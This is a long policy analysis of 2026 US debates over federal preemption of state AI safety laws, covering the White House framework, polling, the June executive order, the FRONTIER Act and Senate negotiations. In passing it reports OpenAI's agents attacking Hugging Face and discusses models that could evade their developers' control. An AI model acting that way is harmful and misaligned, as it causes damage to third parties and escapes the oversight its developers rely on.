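Both sets of concerns support the demand for testing before release. Carson stressed the need to regulate how companies design models as well as how they deploy them, according to Audible's description of a podcast interview with him, *Sharing AI's Bounty*. A government that can require tests for child abuse material in training data could use similar powers to require tests for help with biological weapons.

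The other demands in his article have less to do with catastrophic risk. Congress could pass a duty of care for children, pay artists and make data centres cover their full electricity costs, and still override every state rule on that risk.

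## Did everyone worried about advanced AI oppose it?

No. The Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both campaign mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the framework. But Dean Ball, who had drafted a transparency law for frontier developers, supported it, and the Foundation for American Innovation praised it while listing the safety rules it lacked. Several people on both sides saw that safety rules were missing, but they disagreed about whether to accept an incomplete text as the basis for a deal.

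### The Future of Life Institute

Two days after the framework came out, the institute published Michael Kleinman's statement, along with talking points by his colleague Jones (2026) in *Statement*. Kleinman said AI was already harming families and eliminating jobs, and that it threatened to "replace humans wholesale". He rejected any framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails". That leaves open whether the institute would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. Kleinman did not say which rules would be strong enough, and did not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

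Jones described the framework as a request to "codify the moratorium" that the Senate had rejected in 2025. According to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), the House version of that moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted generally applicable laws. The White House kept that exemption, asked Congress to preempt only laws that impose "undue burdens" or have certain forbidden aims, and added some federal rules, mostly on child safety. These differences make the comparison unfair to much of the framework, but it is fair for frontier safety, where states would again lose their powers and Congress would put almost nothing in their place.

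### What pollsters asked about preemption

Jones also wrote that "poll after poll" showed nobody liked preemption except Big Tech. Several groups had commissioned polls on the question in 2025:

- In mid-May, Echelon Insights asked 1,022 registered voters about the moratorium in the budget bill. The sponsor's announcement is Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Fifty-nine per cent opposed the moratorium. Among Republicans, half opposed it and 31% supported it.
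- YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about a later version of the moratorium, on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 55% opposed it and 18% supported it.
- In November, YouGov asked about adding preemption to the defence bill. The result was 57% against and 19% in favour, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*.
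- Another advocacy group found that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill, as reported in Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*.

These polls support Jones's main point, but "no one" is wrong. Nearly a fifth of voters favoured preemption in both YouGov polls, and about a quarter took neither side. All three sponsors were also campaigning against preemption. For example, the Institute for Family Studies asked in *Poll* why politicians would "keep pushing an idea voters clearly don't want".

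The questions were about a moratorium, using a defence bill to pass preemption, or what party leaders should do. A voter could object in each case and still accept a national law that replaced state rules with strong federal ones.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026, just before the framework came out. In its *AI Topline*, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Democrats favoured federal leadership somewhat more than Republicans did.

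Supporters of preemption could cite that result, but people can want Washington to lead without wanting Congress to stop the states from acting. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026).

The public also didn't seem to want the "minimally burdensome" standard the White House proposed. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Two months after the framework's release, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Most Americans probably wanted stronger federal rules and disliked blocking state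 rules without them. That view is close to Kleinman's position and more moderate than Jones's talking point.

### Did the White House hide the request?

Jones called it a "fun fact" that the White House had left preemption out of its press release because it knew how unpopular the idea was. The White House did not use the word there, but its warning about a "patchwork" of state laws implied a request for preemption.

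At least one supporter understood this. Citizens Against Government Waste's *White House Releases Framework for AI* (2026) quotes the passage as proof that the administration considers a national framework essential. The group had called for preemption earlier that month. The White House's release also linked to the full text, whose last part has a heading that includes the words "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws". The White House may have softened the release's wording with the polls in mind, but it did not hide that it wanted to preempt state laws.

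### The Alliance for Secure AI

Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, focused on jobs. He told Kim and O'Brien that some companies were openly hoping to replace human labour, and that "tinkering at the edges with upskilling and job training" would make no difference. The framework contains no protections against out-of-control AI agents or the widespread replacement of workers, and Kim and O'Brien reported that some safety advocates were pressing Blackburn and other influential Republicans to insist on both.

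The Foundation for American Innovation supported the framework but shared some of Steinhauser's doubts about its proposals on jobs, which it called "perhaps the weakest section". It said US training programmes had a poor record and were not designed for white-collar workers, who may be among those AI affects most. In the White House's defence, it said that nobody knows how large the effect on jobs will be and that workable ideas are scarce. It suggested collecting better data on the labour market, though that would not protect jobs either.

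Steinhauser's published remarks did not address preemption, but a colleague discussed it in August. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argued that a federal law was needed because developers had no clear legal duties and federal agencies had no formal instructions. Knapp feared that a fight over preemption would "derail" that law, and wrote that Congress should judge a bill by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI and need not settle every question about state and federal power at once.

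The March framework does badly on that test because it would give federal agencies no new authority over developers. Knapp's advice to set preemption aside would also be hard to follow, since preemption was what the White House and its allies most wanted from a bill.

### Supporters who saw the same gap

The Foundation for American Innovation supported the White House framework. It said that after the 2025 moratorium failed, people had reached a "deviously simple consensus" that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework, but had not agreed on what that framework should contain. The foundation thought the White House had now begun to answer that question. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* was more critical, saying the text was thin on details and broke no new ground.

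The foundation then pointed out that the White House had not asked for transparency or safety testing requirements for frontier companies, or for protections for industry whistleblowers. It urged Congress to set national transparency rules "sooner rather than later" because states were already passing such rules. It also told the administration to follow its own advice on free speech, because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic that week. It nonetheless called the framework "an immensely reasonable baseline" on which Congress could build.

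Mowshowitz had complained about much the same omissions and refused to support the framework unless states could keep their frontier safety laws. The foundation was willing to endorse it first and ask for improvements later. The drawback is that if negotiations start from a text with no duties for frontier developers, the White House can treat each new duty as a concession and ask for something in return.

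Endorsing the framework early carried limited risk in March, because Republicans needed Democratic votes to get a bill through the Senate and so could not pass the framework unchanged on their own. A group that endorsed it could still oppose a final bill without safety rules, and in the meantime might have more influence with the people drafting the bill.

Ball's support is more surprising, given his own earlier proposal. He had long written about the danger of state overregulation in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. But his draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would have paired limits on state AI regulation with federal transparency rules for frontier AI, which Bullock considered slightly stronger than the existing state rules. The bill would also have set up a "three-year national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary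 state laws. The White House asked for preemption without the transparency rules and with no time limit.

Ball supported the framework for a different reason. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Ball said he was "especially heartened" by Part IV and agreed that Congress should protect the free speech of AI developers and users from government coercion. Mowshowitz also praised Part IV and had praised Ball's draft bill. They still reached different conclusions about the framework, which suggests that they differed mainly over how much to demand before supporting it. Ball's endorsement is not evidence that he had stopped wanting transparency rules.

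Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the framework was a considerable improvement on Blackburn's draft bill, according to Mowshowitz, who agreed. Someone mainly worried about lawsuits, new mandates or the security of model weights could reasonably think so, but advocates of mandatory testing of frontier models before release would probably prefer Blackburn's draft, which included it. A safety advocate could also prefer no federal law to the framework, because California's law would then remain in force.

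### Why have one national standard?

The general argument for a single standard starts from the fact that an AI developer usually trains one model for the whole country, while an insurer can sell a different policy in each state. If Illinois required a particular test during training, the requirement would in effect cover the model used in Texas too. Other states could add their own requirements, and some might conflict.

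R Street's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls existing state laws confusing, contradictory and costly, and warns that they could weaken the United States in its competition with China. R Street expects a federal law to provide common definitions and clarify which level of government is responsible for what.

A second argument concerns democratic authority. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that a state's powers end at its borders and that a large population or economy does not entitle it to act for the federal government. People outside California use the same models but did not elect the legislators who wrote SB 53.

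Knapp thinks the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality". New York built on California's work, and Illinois then passed a law that built on both, so Knapp expects a few states to create a "de-facto national standard". This describes frontier safety laws well, since the RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions as SB 53. But Knapp also cites a New York law, the first of its kind, that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and a patchwork begins with rules that only one state has.

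Convergence among state laws also does not resolve Frazier's objection. If other states copy California, companies face fewer conflicting rules, but California has more influence over people who cannot vote there.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law and AI, writes that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development, because that development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. Early state rules can also be hard to undo, which is a reason for Congress to act soon. But Bullock found that the state AI laws in effect in late 2025 did not place significant burdens on companies, so the harm from overregulation was still speculative.

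Bullock mainly objects that nobody can sensibly divide authority over a new technology in advance. Early electricity companies had to generate power within a few miles of their customers, and cities were the main regulators. Later technology let companies transmit electricity over long distances. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale electricity and left retail sales to the states. A legislator in the 1880s could not have planned that division. Bullock expects AI to need similar gradual adjustment.

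In the meantime, Bullock proposes that Congress preempt state laws only on subjects that Congress itself regulates. If it passed transparency rules and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, it could override the matching parts of SB 53 but not, say, state laws on self-driving cars.

Bullock accepts that Congress can be right to remove state rules without replacing them. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting its own regulation of them. But it had decades of experience with air travel, and it left most state aviation laws in place. By this standard, the White House's request that states stay out of "AI development" is hard to justify. The category is broad, governments have little experience of regulating it, and the White House did not explain why no level of government should regulate it.

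### National security as a federal task

Supporters of preemption have their strongest case on frontier models. A biological or cyber attack could harm people far beyond the state where a developer is based, and officials may need classified information and help from foreign governments to prevent one. In his 2025 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee (*Kevin Frazier Testimony*), Frazier treated the regulation of frontier models as a federal matter on grounds of national security and economic stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found the case for federal regulation strongest for model development, though it thought state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term.

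An opinion piece on Fox News goes further, arguing that states acting alone often have to rely on liability, which punishes companies after the harm, while preventing the most serious risks requires expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. The point about classified systems is sound, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act work mainly through duties that apply before anyone is hurt, not through liability.

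Federal agencies may be the best judges of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but to justify stopping California from collecting safety plans from the company that made it, supporters would also have to show that state rules interfere with the agencies' work. A state might, for example, force a company to publish details of a weakness that federal agencies wanted to keep secret. The White House asserts that AI development has "key foreign policy and national security implications" but gives no example of a state law that interferes with foreign policy or national security.

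The Foundation for American Innovation thought the federal government was best placed to deal with these threats, but only if Congress paid for the technical staff. It said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main in-house group for evaluating AI models, would need this money.

Critics replied that states should not give up their powers before federal rules exist. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said states "must retain the ability" to protect the public until the federal government ensures that companies develop and use AI safely, Common Dreams reported. Route Fifty's January commentary *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) warned that early preemption would give more power to a few federal offices and dominant vendors, and leave communities with fewer ways to prevent harm. The historical record partly supports the critics. Bullock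 found that Congress preempted state laws on railways, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet only after the federal government had decided how to regulate each technology.

But if critics refused to discuss preemption until federal rules were in place, they might never get those rules. Preemption is what the White House and much of the industry want most, so it is the most valuable thing the critics can trade. Bullock saw the push for it as a rare opportunity to get meaningful federal AI policy, though one that would probably come to nothing. A single bill could introduce federal safety rules and displace the matching state rules at the same time. That would satisfy Beyer's condition if the federal rules were strong enough, but the framework contained no safety rules for frontier developers.

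### Groups with other priorities

Consumer and privacy groups opposed the framework mainly because of harms that AI already causes. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called it a "hollow document" and said preemption would leave almost no US regulation of AI. His claim overlooks the general state laws the White House wanted to keep. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) that the framework had no general privacy protections and that its exceptions to preemption did not mention state privacy laws. It also suspected that Part IV, which Ball and Mowshowitz had praised, was meant to make AI companies carry conservative views. In *Quick React*, Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America welcomed the proposals on scams and children's data but called the clause on third parties a "MASSIVE red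 flag", because penalties for developers are one of the few ways to act against AI-driven scams and deepfakes. These groups were useful allies for safety advocates in March, but a federal bill with strict rules for frontier models and broad preemption might satisfy some safety advocates and still remove the state laws that privacy groups care about.

Supporters of light regulation liked the framework partly for what it left out. Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, whose backers include several major technology firms. He told Roll Call that the White House had avoided "alarmism" about unemployment, while Steinhauser thought it had done far too little on the subject. R Street agreed with the White House that Congress should not create a new AI regulator. It did not want Congress to override every state AI law, and expected preemption to apply especially to "large frontier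 AI labs and models" while many other state policies survived. Mowshowitz would have accepted nearly the opposite, with states keeping their frontier safety laws and losing many of the others. Both could describe their position as support for limited preemption, so it is hard to tell from that phrase alone whether SB 53 would survive.

### How the positions compare

| Respondent | Main reason | View of preemption | What might change its mind |
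|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | States would lose their powers without federal guardrails | Opposed on these terms | "Meaningful guardrails", which it did not define |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Too little on catastrophic risk and job losses | Should not hold up a federal law | A bill that improves oversight of advanced AI |
| Foundation for American Innovation | A reasonable start for negotiations | In favour, as part of a national framework | Possibly a final bill without frontier transparency rules |
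| Dean Ball | Protection from federal coercion over speech | In favour; his own draft paired it with transparency rules | Not stated |
| Consumer Federation of America | Weak enforcement against scams, deepfakes and other present harms | Opposed to every AI moratorium | Probably very little |
| R Street | A light national standard would help innovation | In favour, especially for frontier models | New mandates and open-ended liability like those in Blackburn's draft |

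## Did later federal proposals meet the objections?

Later federal proposals partly met the objections. In March, safety advocates objected mainly that the framework contained no safety rules for frontier models and would have stopped states from writing their own. By July, members of Congress had drafted federal rules that went further than California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Their bills would still have taken power from the states, although the July version would have taken much less than the White House had requested. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of them.

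House Democrats responded first, in March, with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would have forbidden preemption. The bill dealt only with the second objection, because it would have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place but imposed no new federal duties on frontier developers. It had little chance of becoming law because Republicans controlled Congress and the president wanted preemption.

### The June executive order

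President Trump took the White House's next step on frontier models without Congress, signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the White House, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

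The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests and a voluntary access arrangement, Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Agencies would use the tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need a review. Under the arrangement, developers would give the government and some trusted partners access to those models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out using the arrangement as a mandatory licensing system.

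Officials said in early August that the White House's framework for testing AI models was finished, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 4 August, the White House went through it with representatives of more than ten companies. Officials told them that the reviews would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

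The order improved on the framework in one respect by letting national security agencies see a model before its release if the developer agreed. But the reviews concerned hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that could evade its developer's control, might not qualify for review. The order did not affect state laws.

In practice, companies had less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in effect forced the company to withdraw it from the public, as Bullock explains. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that companies could not really refuse once the White House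 saw a national security risk.

The administration was now restricting models without having published rules for doing so. Five Democratic senators asked it to explain its criteria. Bullock, who wants stronger federal oversight, complained that Anthropic had received no due process and that officials had relied on powers not designed for frontier AI. An advocate could welcome the government's new interest in dangerous models and still think restrictions without published rules were a poor substitute for a law.

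### The Great American AI Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan accepted it in return for federal safety rules.

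Most of those rules follow SB 53. The draft keeps SB 53's thresholds for revenue ($500 million a year) and catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage), and its deadlines for reporting incidents. As in California, developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, but fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. A company that broke the rules for a month could owe about $30 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

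The largest addition was a system of audits. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private auditors known as independent verification organisations. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one to check whether the company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough.

The second check addresses the vague plans that SB 53 allows. Bullock cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones, general description of its practices. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these plans. CAISI would also get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries.

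CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or refusing to hand over records, but Bullock found it unclear whether a company would have to act on an auditor's criticism. The whistleblower section was weaker than California's because it protected employees who reported a violation of federal AI law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office told Bullock it might be willing to fix both problems.

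The draft would also require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate the share of job losses it caused. That went further than the training programmes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had dismissed in March, but it would not have prevented layoffs. On free speech, the part of the framework Mowshowitz liked best, the draft proposed only a study of how the government pressures AI companies.

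### A three-year bar on state laws

In exchange, Congress would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI. This preemption was narrower than the framework's, which had no time limit and would also have restricted some laws on the use of AI.

Trahan's office acknowledged that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. Some commentators thought the bar on state laws would cover little beyond the three safety laws.

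Bullock disagreed, because courts often consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the ban did this in effect, even though it was formally a rule for sellers.

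The same reasoning could apply to AI. The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If a state required chatbot operators to stop their products from encouraging self-harm, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the rule as regulation of development. Bullock thought the draft might override several state chatbot laws for this reason, and that it would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

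He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet passed. He expected more ambitious state laws between 2027 and 2029, as models became more capable and their risks harder to deny, and the draft would have blocked many of those laws. States had also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal standard written in 2026 might remain in place long after it was out of date.

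### Why the safety groups opposed the draft

ARI's Brad Carson called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling and leave states unable to respond to new harms. His description was accurate for AI development, where states could not have gone beyond the federal rules, but states would have kept much of their power to regulate how people use AI. ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

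Steinhauser was more positive. He praised the draft's bipartisan authorship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection. Someone concerned only with frontier models might have accepted the exchange, because the federal rules were stronger than the state rules they would replace. Steinhauser objected that parents and consumers would lose state protections and get little in return.

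Bullock thought this was also bad politics, because child safety campaigners had no reason to give up laws they cared about in exchange for rules on frontier models. He wrote that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors limited preemption to the subjects their own rules covered.

The draft came closer to the bargain Mowshowitz had been open to in 2025, a short ban on state laws in return for strong transparency rules and a government willing to act on them. It included the time limit and the transparency rules, but the government was less certain to act on them because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The draft did not meet Mowshowitz's March condition that states keep their laws on frontier risks.

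Some people in the safety community were enthusiastic about the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier description of it as "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". The White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

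### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They left out the sections on jobs, education and research, and substantially changed the rest.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. This definition would cover a company that spends heavily on research but has few customers, which a $500 million revenue threshold would miss. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their safety plans. Only very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards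 were adequate.

The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for company safety plans within 180 days. A company could no longer satisfy the law with a plan as thin as xAI's. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

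Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below SB 53's threshold.

The test for adequate safeguards may be too weak for people who think even a small chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Safeguards would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion, and the benefits of a commercially successful model could easily exceed that.

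#### Power to stop a model

The framework had given the federal government no power to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

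Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. Until then, the developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim.

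The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent the government from repeating the improvised action against Fable 5 on those grounds, but the government might still use export controls for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

The word "imminent" might restrain the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because a risk is a chance of harm, a literal reading would cover a model that poses a catastrophic risk today even if no disaster were close.

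#### What states could still do

The sponsors also narrowed preemption to developers' disclosures, outside audits of their safety work, and incident reports, all only where they concern catastrophic risk. The clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This was close to the exchange Bullock had recommended.

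It also answered Carson's complaint about "generally applicable" child safety laws, because it would explicitly preserve state laws written to protect minors from AI systems. California's law on summaries of training data would probably survive too, because it does not deal with catastrophic risk.

States might keep some power over frontier models. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down a model, like the one in the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, does not obviously fall within the three subjects. A company would probably argue that it conflicts with the federal system, and the courts would have to decide. SB 53's whistleblower section also appears likely to survive, which matters because Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection in the new bill.

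But the FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no expiry date. It would take less power from the states than the June draft, which would have returned that power after three years, but the loss would last until Congress changed the law. The wording is also unclear about existing laws. States could not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that SB 53, which is already in force, did not impose anything new, although the sponsors evidently meant to replace SB 53.

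### ARI's own terms

In August ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan that shows what kind of preemption it would accept. Under the plan, a company that obeyed a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, but only if the federal rule was at least as protective. If Congress required an audit every year and California required one every six months, the company would still have to follow California's rule. States could also regulate anything the federal law did not cover. In a separate outline, ARI listed "narrow state law preemption" as part of a serious federal law.

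ARI's plan is consistent with Carson's complaint in June because it would set minimum federal requirements and let states exceed them. It would do less for companies that want a single set of national rules, since each state could still add stricter requirements.

ARI also wanted the government, not private auditors, to examine frontier developers at first, because no healthy market for such auditors exists. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct. ARI thought auditors should have no such protection once the system relied mainly on their work. It also wanted companies to file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI systems were doing, since faster research could make safety standards obsolete before officials updated them.

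ARI's proposal on emergency powers would protect companies more in one respect than the House sponsors' FRONTIER Act. Emergency orders under ARI's proposal would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, while under the FRONTIER Act a company might wait six weeks before a court could consider most of its objections. ARI's whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

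### The Senate talks and the November outline

By September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. They had not published any text, but Reuters learned the terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The senators were considering a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. They were also considering letting the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court. These ideas went well beyond SB 53, which lets companies choose their own precautions.

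The bill would override state AI laws, but it was unclear how many. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That scope might leave out loss of control, the danger that worries many safety advocates most.

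In November, an outline for a SAFE AI Act proposed keeping states' stronger laws. On that point it was closer to ARI's plan than to the House bill.

| Proposal | Federal rules for frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, March | None | Bars states from regulating AI development, with no end date |
| GUARDRAILS Act, March | None | Forbids preemption |
| Executive order, June | Voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities | None |
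| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Bars laws specifically regulating AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety plans with minimum standards, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Bars state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| ARI's plan, August | Minimum standards, government examinations, reports on automated research and emergency orders | Leaves stronger state rules in place |
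| Senate talks, September | Duty of care and power to block a release | Overrides state laws, with the scope unpublished |

### What caused the change?

The best-documented cause, and the one Bullock gives, is Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Officials who had played down the dangers soon talked about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the draft. Advocates had warned about such abilities for years, but Mythos was a specific and immediate problem for officials.

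The July attack on Hugging Face came too late to explain most of the shift, because Trump had already signed the June order and Obernolte and Trahan had already published their draft. The White House's August announcement followed a deadline set in June, so it is not good evidence that the attack changed policy. The attack probably made the Senate negotiators' proposals easier to defend, but the reporting on the talks does not show that the attack inspired them.

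AI companies also wanted legislation but disagreed about what it should contain. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI wanted national rules to replace state ones. Gao reported that Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous releases, and opposed removing state safety laws unless Congress passed something equally strong. Google preferred an independent body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. A Republican who distrusted safety groups could therefore support regulation and still claim some industry backing.

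The companies' influence is hard to separate from the advocates', because Anthropic helped fund Carson's Public First Action and many employees of AI companies share the safety groups' concerns.

The clearest sign of earlier safety work is in the text of the June draft. Bullock found that Obernolte and Trahan had copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. The three state laws gave Congress a tested starting point, so the federal sponsors could add audits and rulemaking without inventing the rest. This shows the influence of the people who wrote and passed those laws, but not that the reaction to the framework in March made any difference.

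The advocates are more likely to have influenced the change between June and July. Obernolte said he had released the draft to hear from experts and the public before introducing a bill. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Bullock all criticised its preemption, and seven weeks later the sponsors narrowed it. The timing is consistent with the advocates' influence, but child safety campaigners and other groups had made similar complaints, and the sponsors have not credited the safety groups in any statement. Bullock had also asked for stronger whistleblower protection, but the July bill appears to have none.

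The approaching elections gave both parties reasons to negotiate, since Republicans might lose control of Congress and Democrats might get better terms by waiting. But the June and July bills came months before the elections, so the results cannot explain them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). But campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's did poorly, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

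Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Democrats will have less need to accept broad preemption to get a vote. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

It isn't clear what Trump would sign. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks, who had helped prepare the framework, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

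State law will keep changing in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress's term begins.
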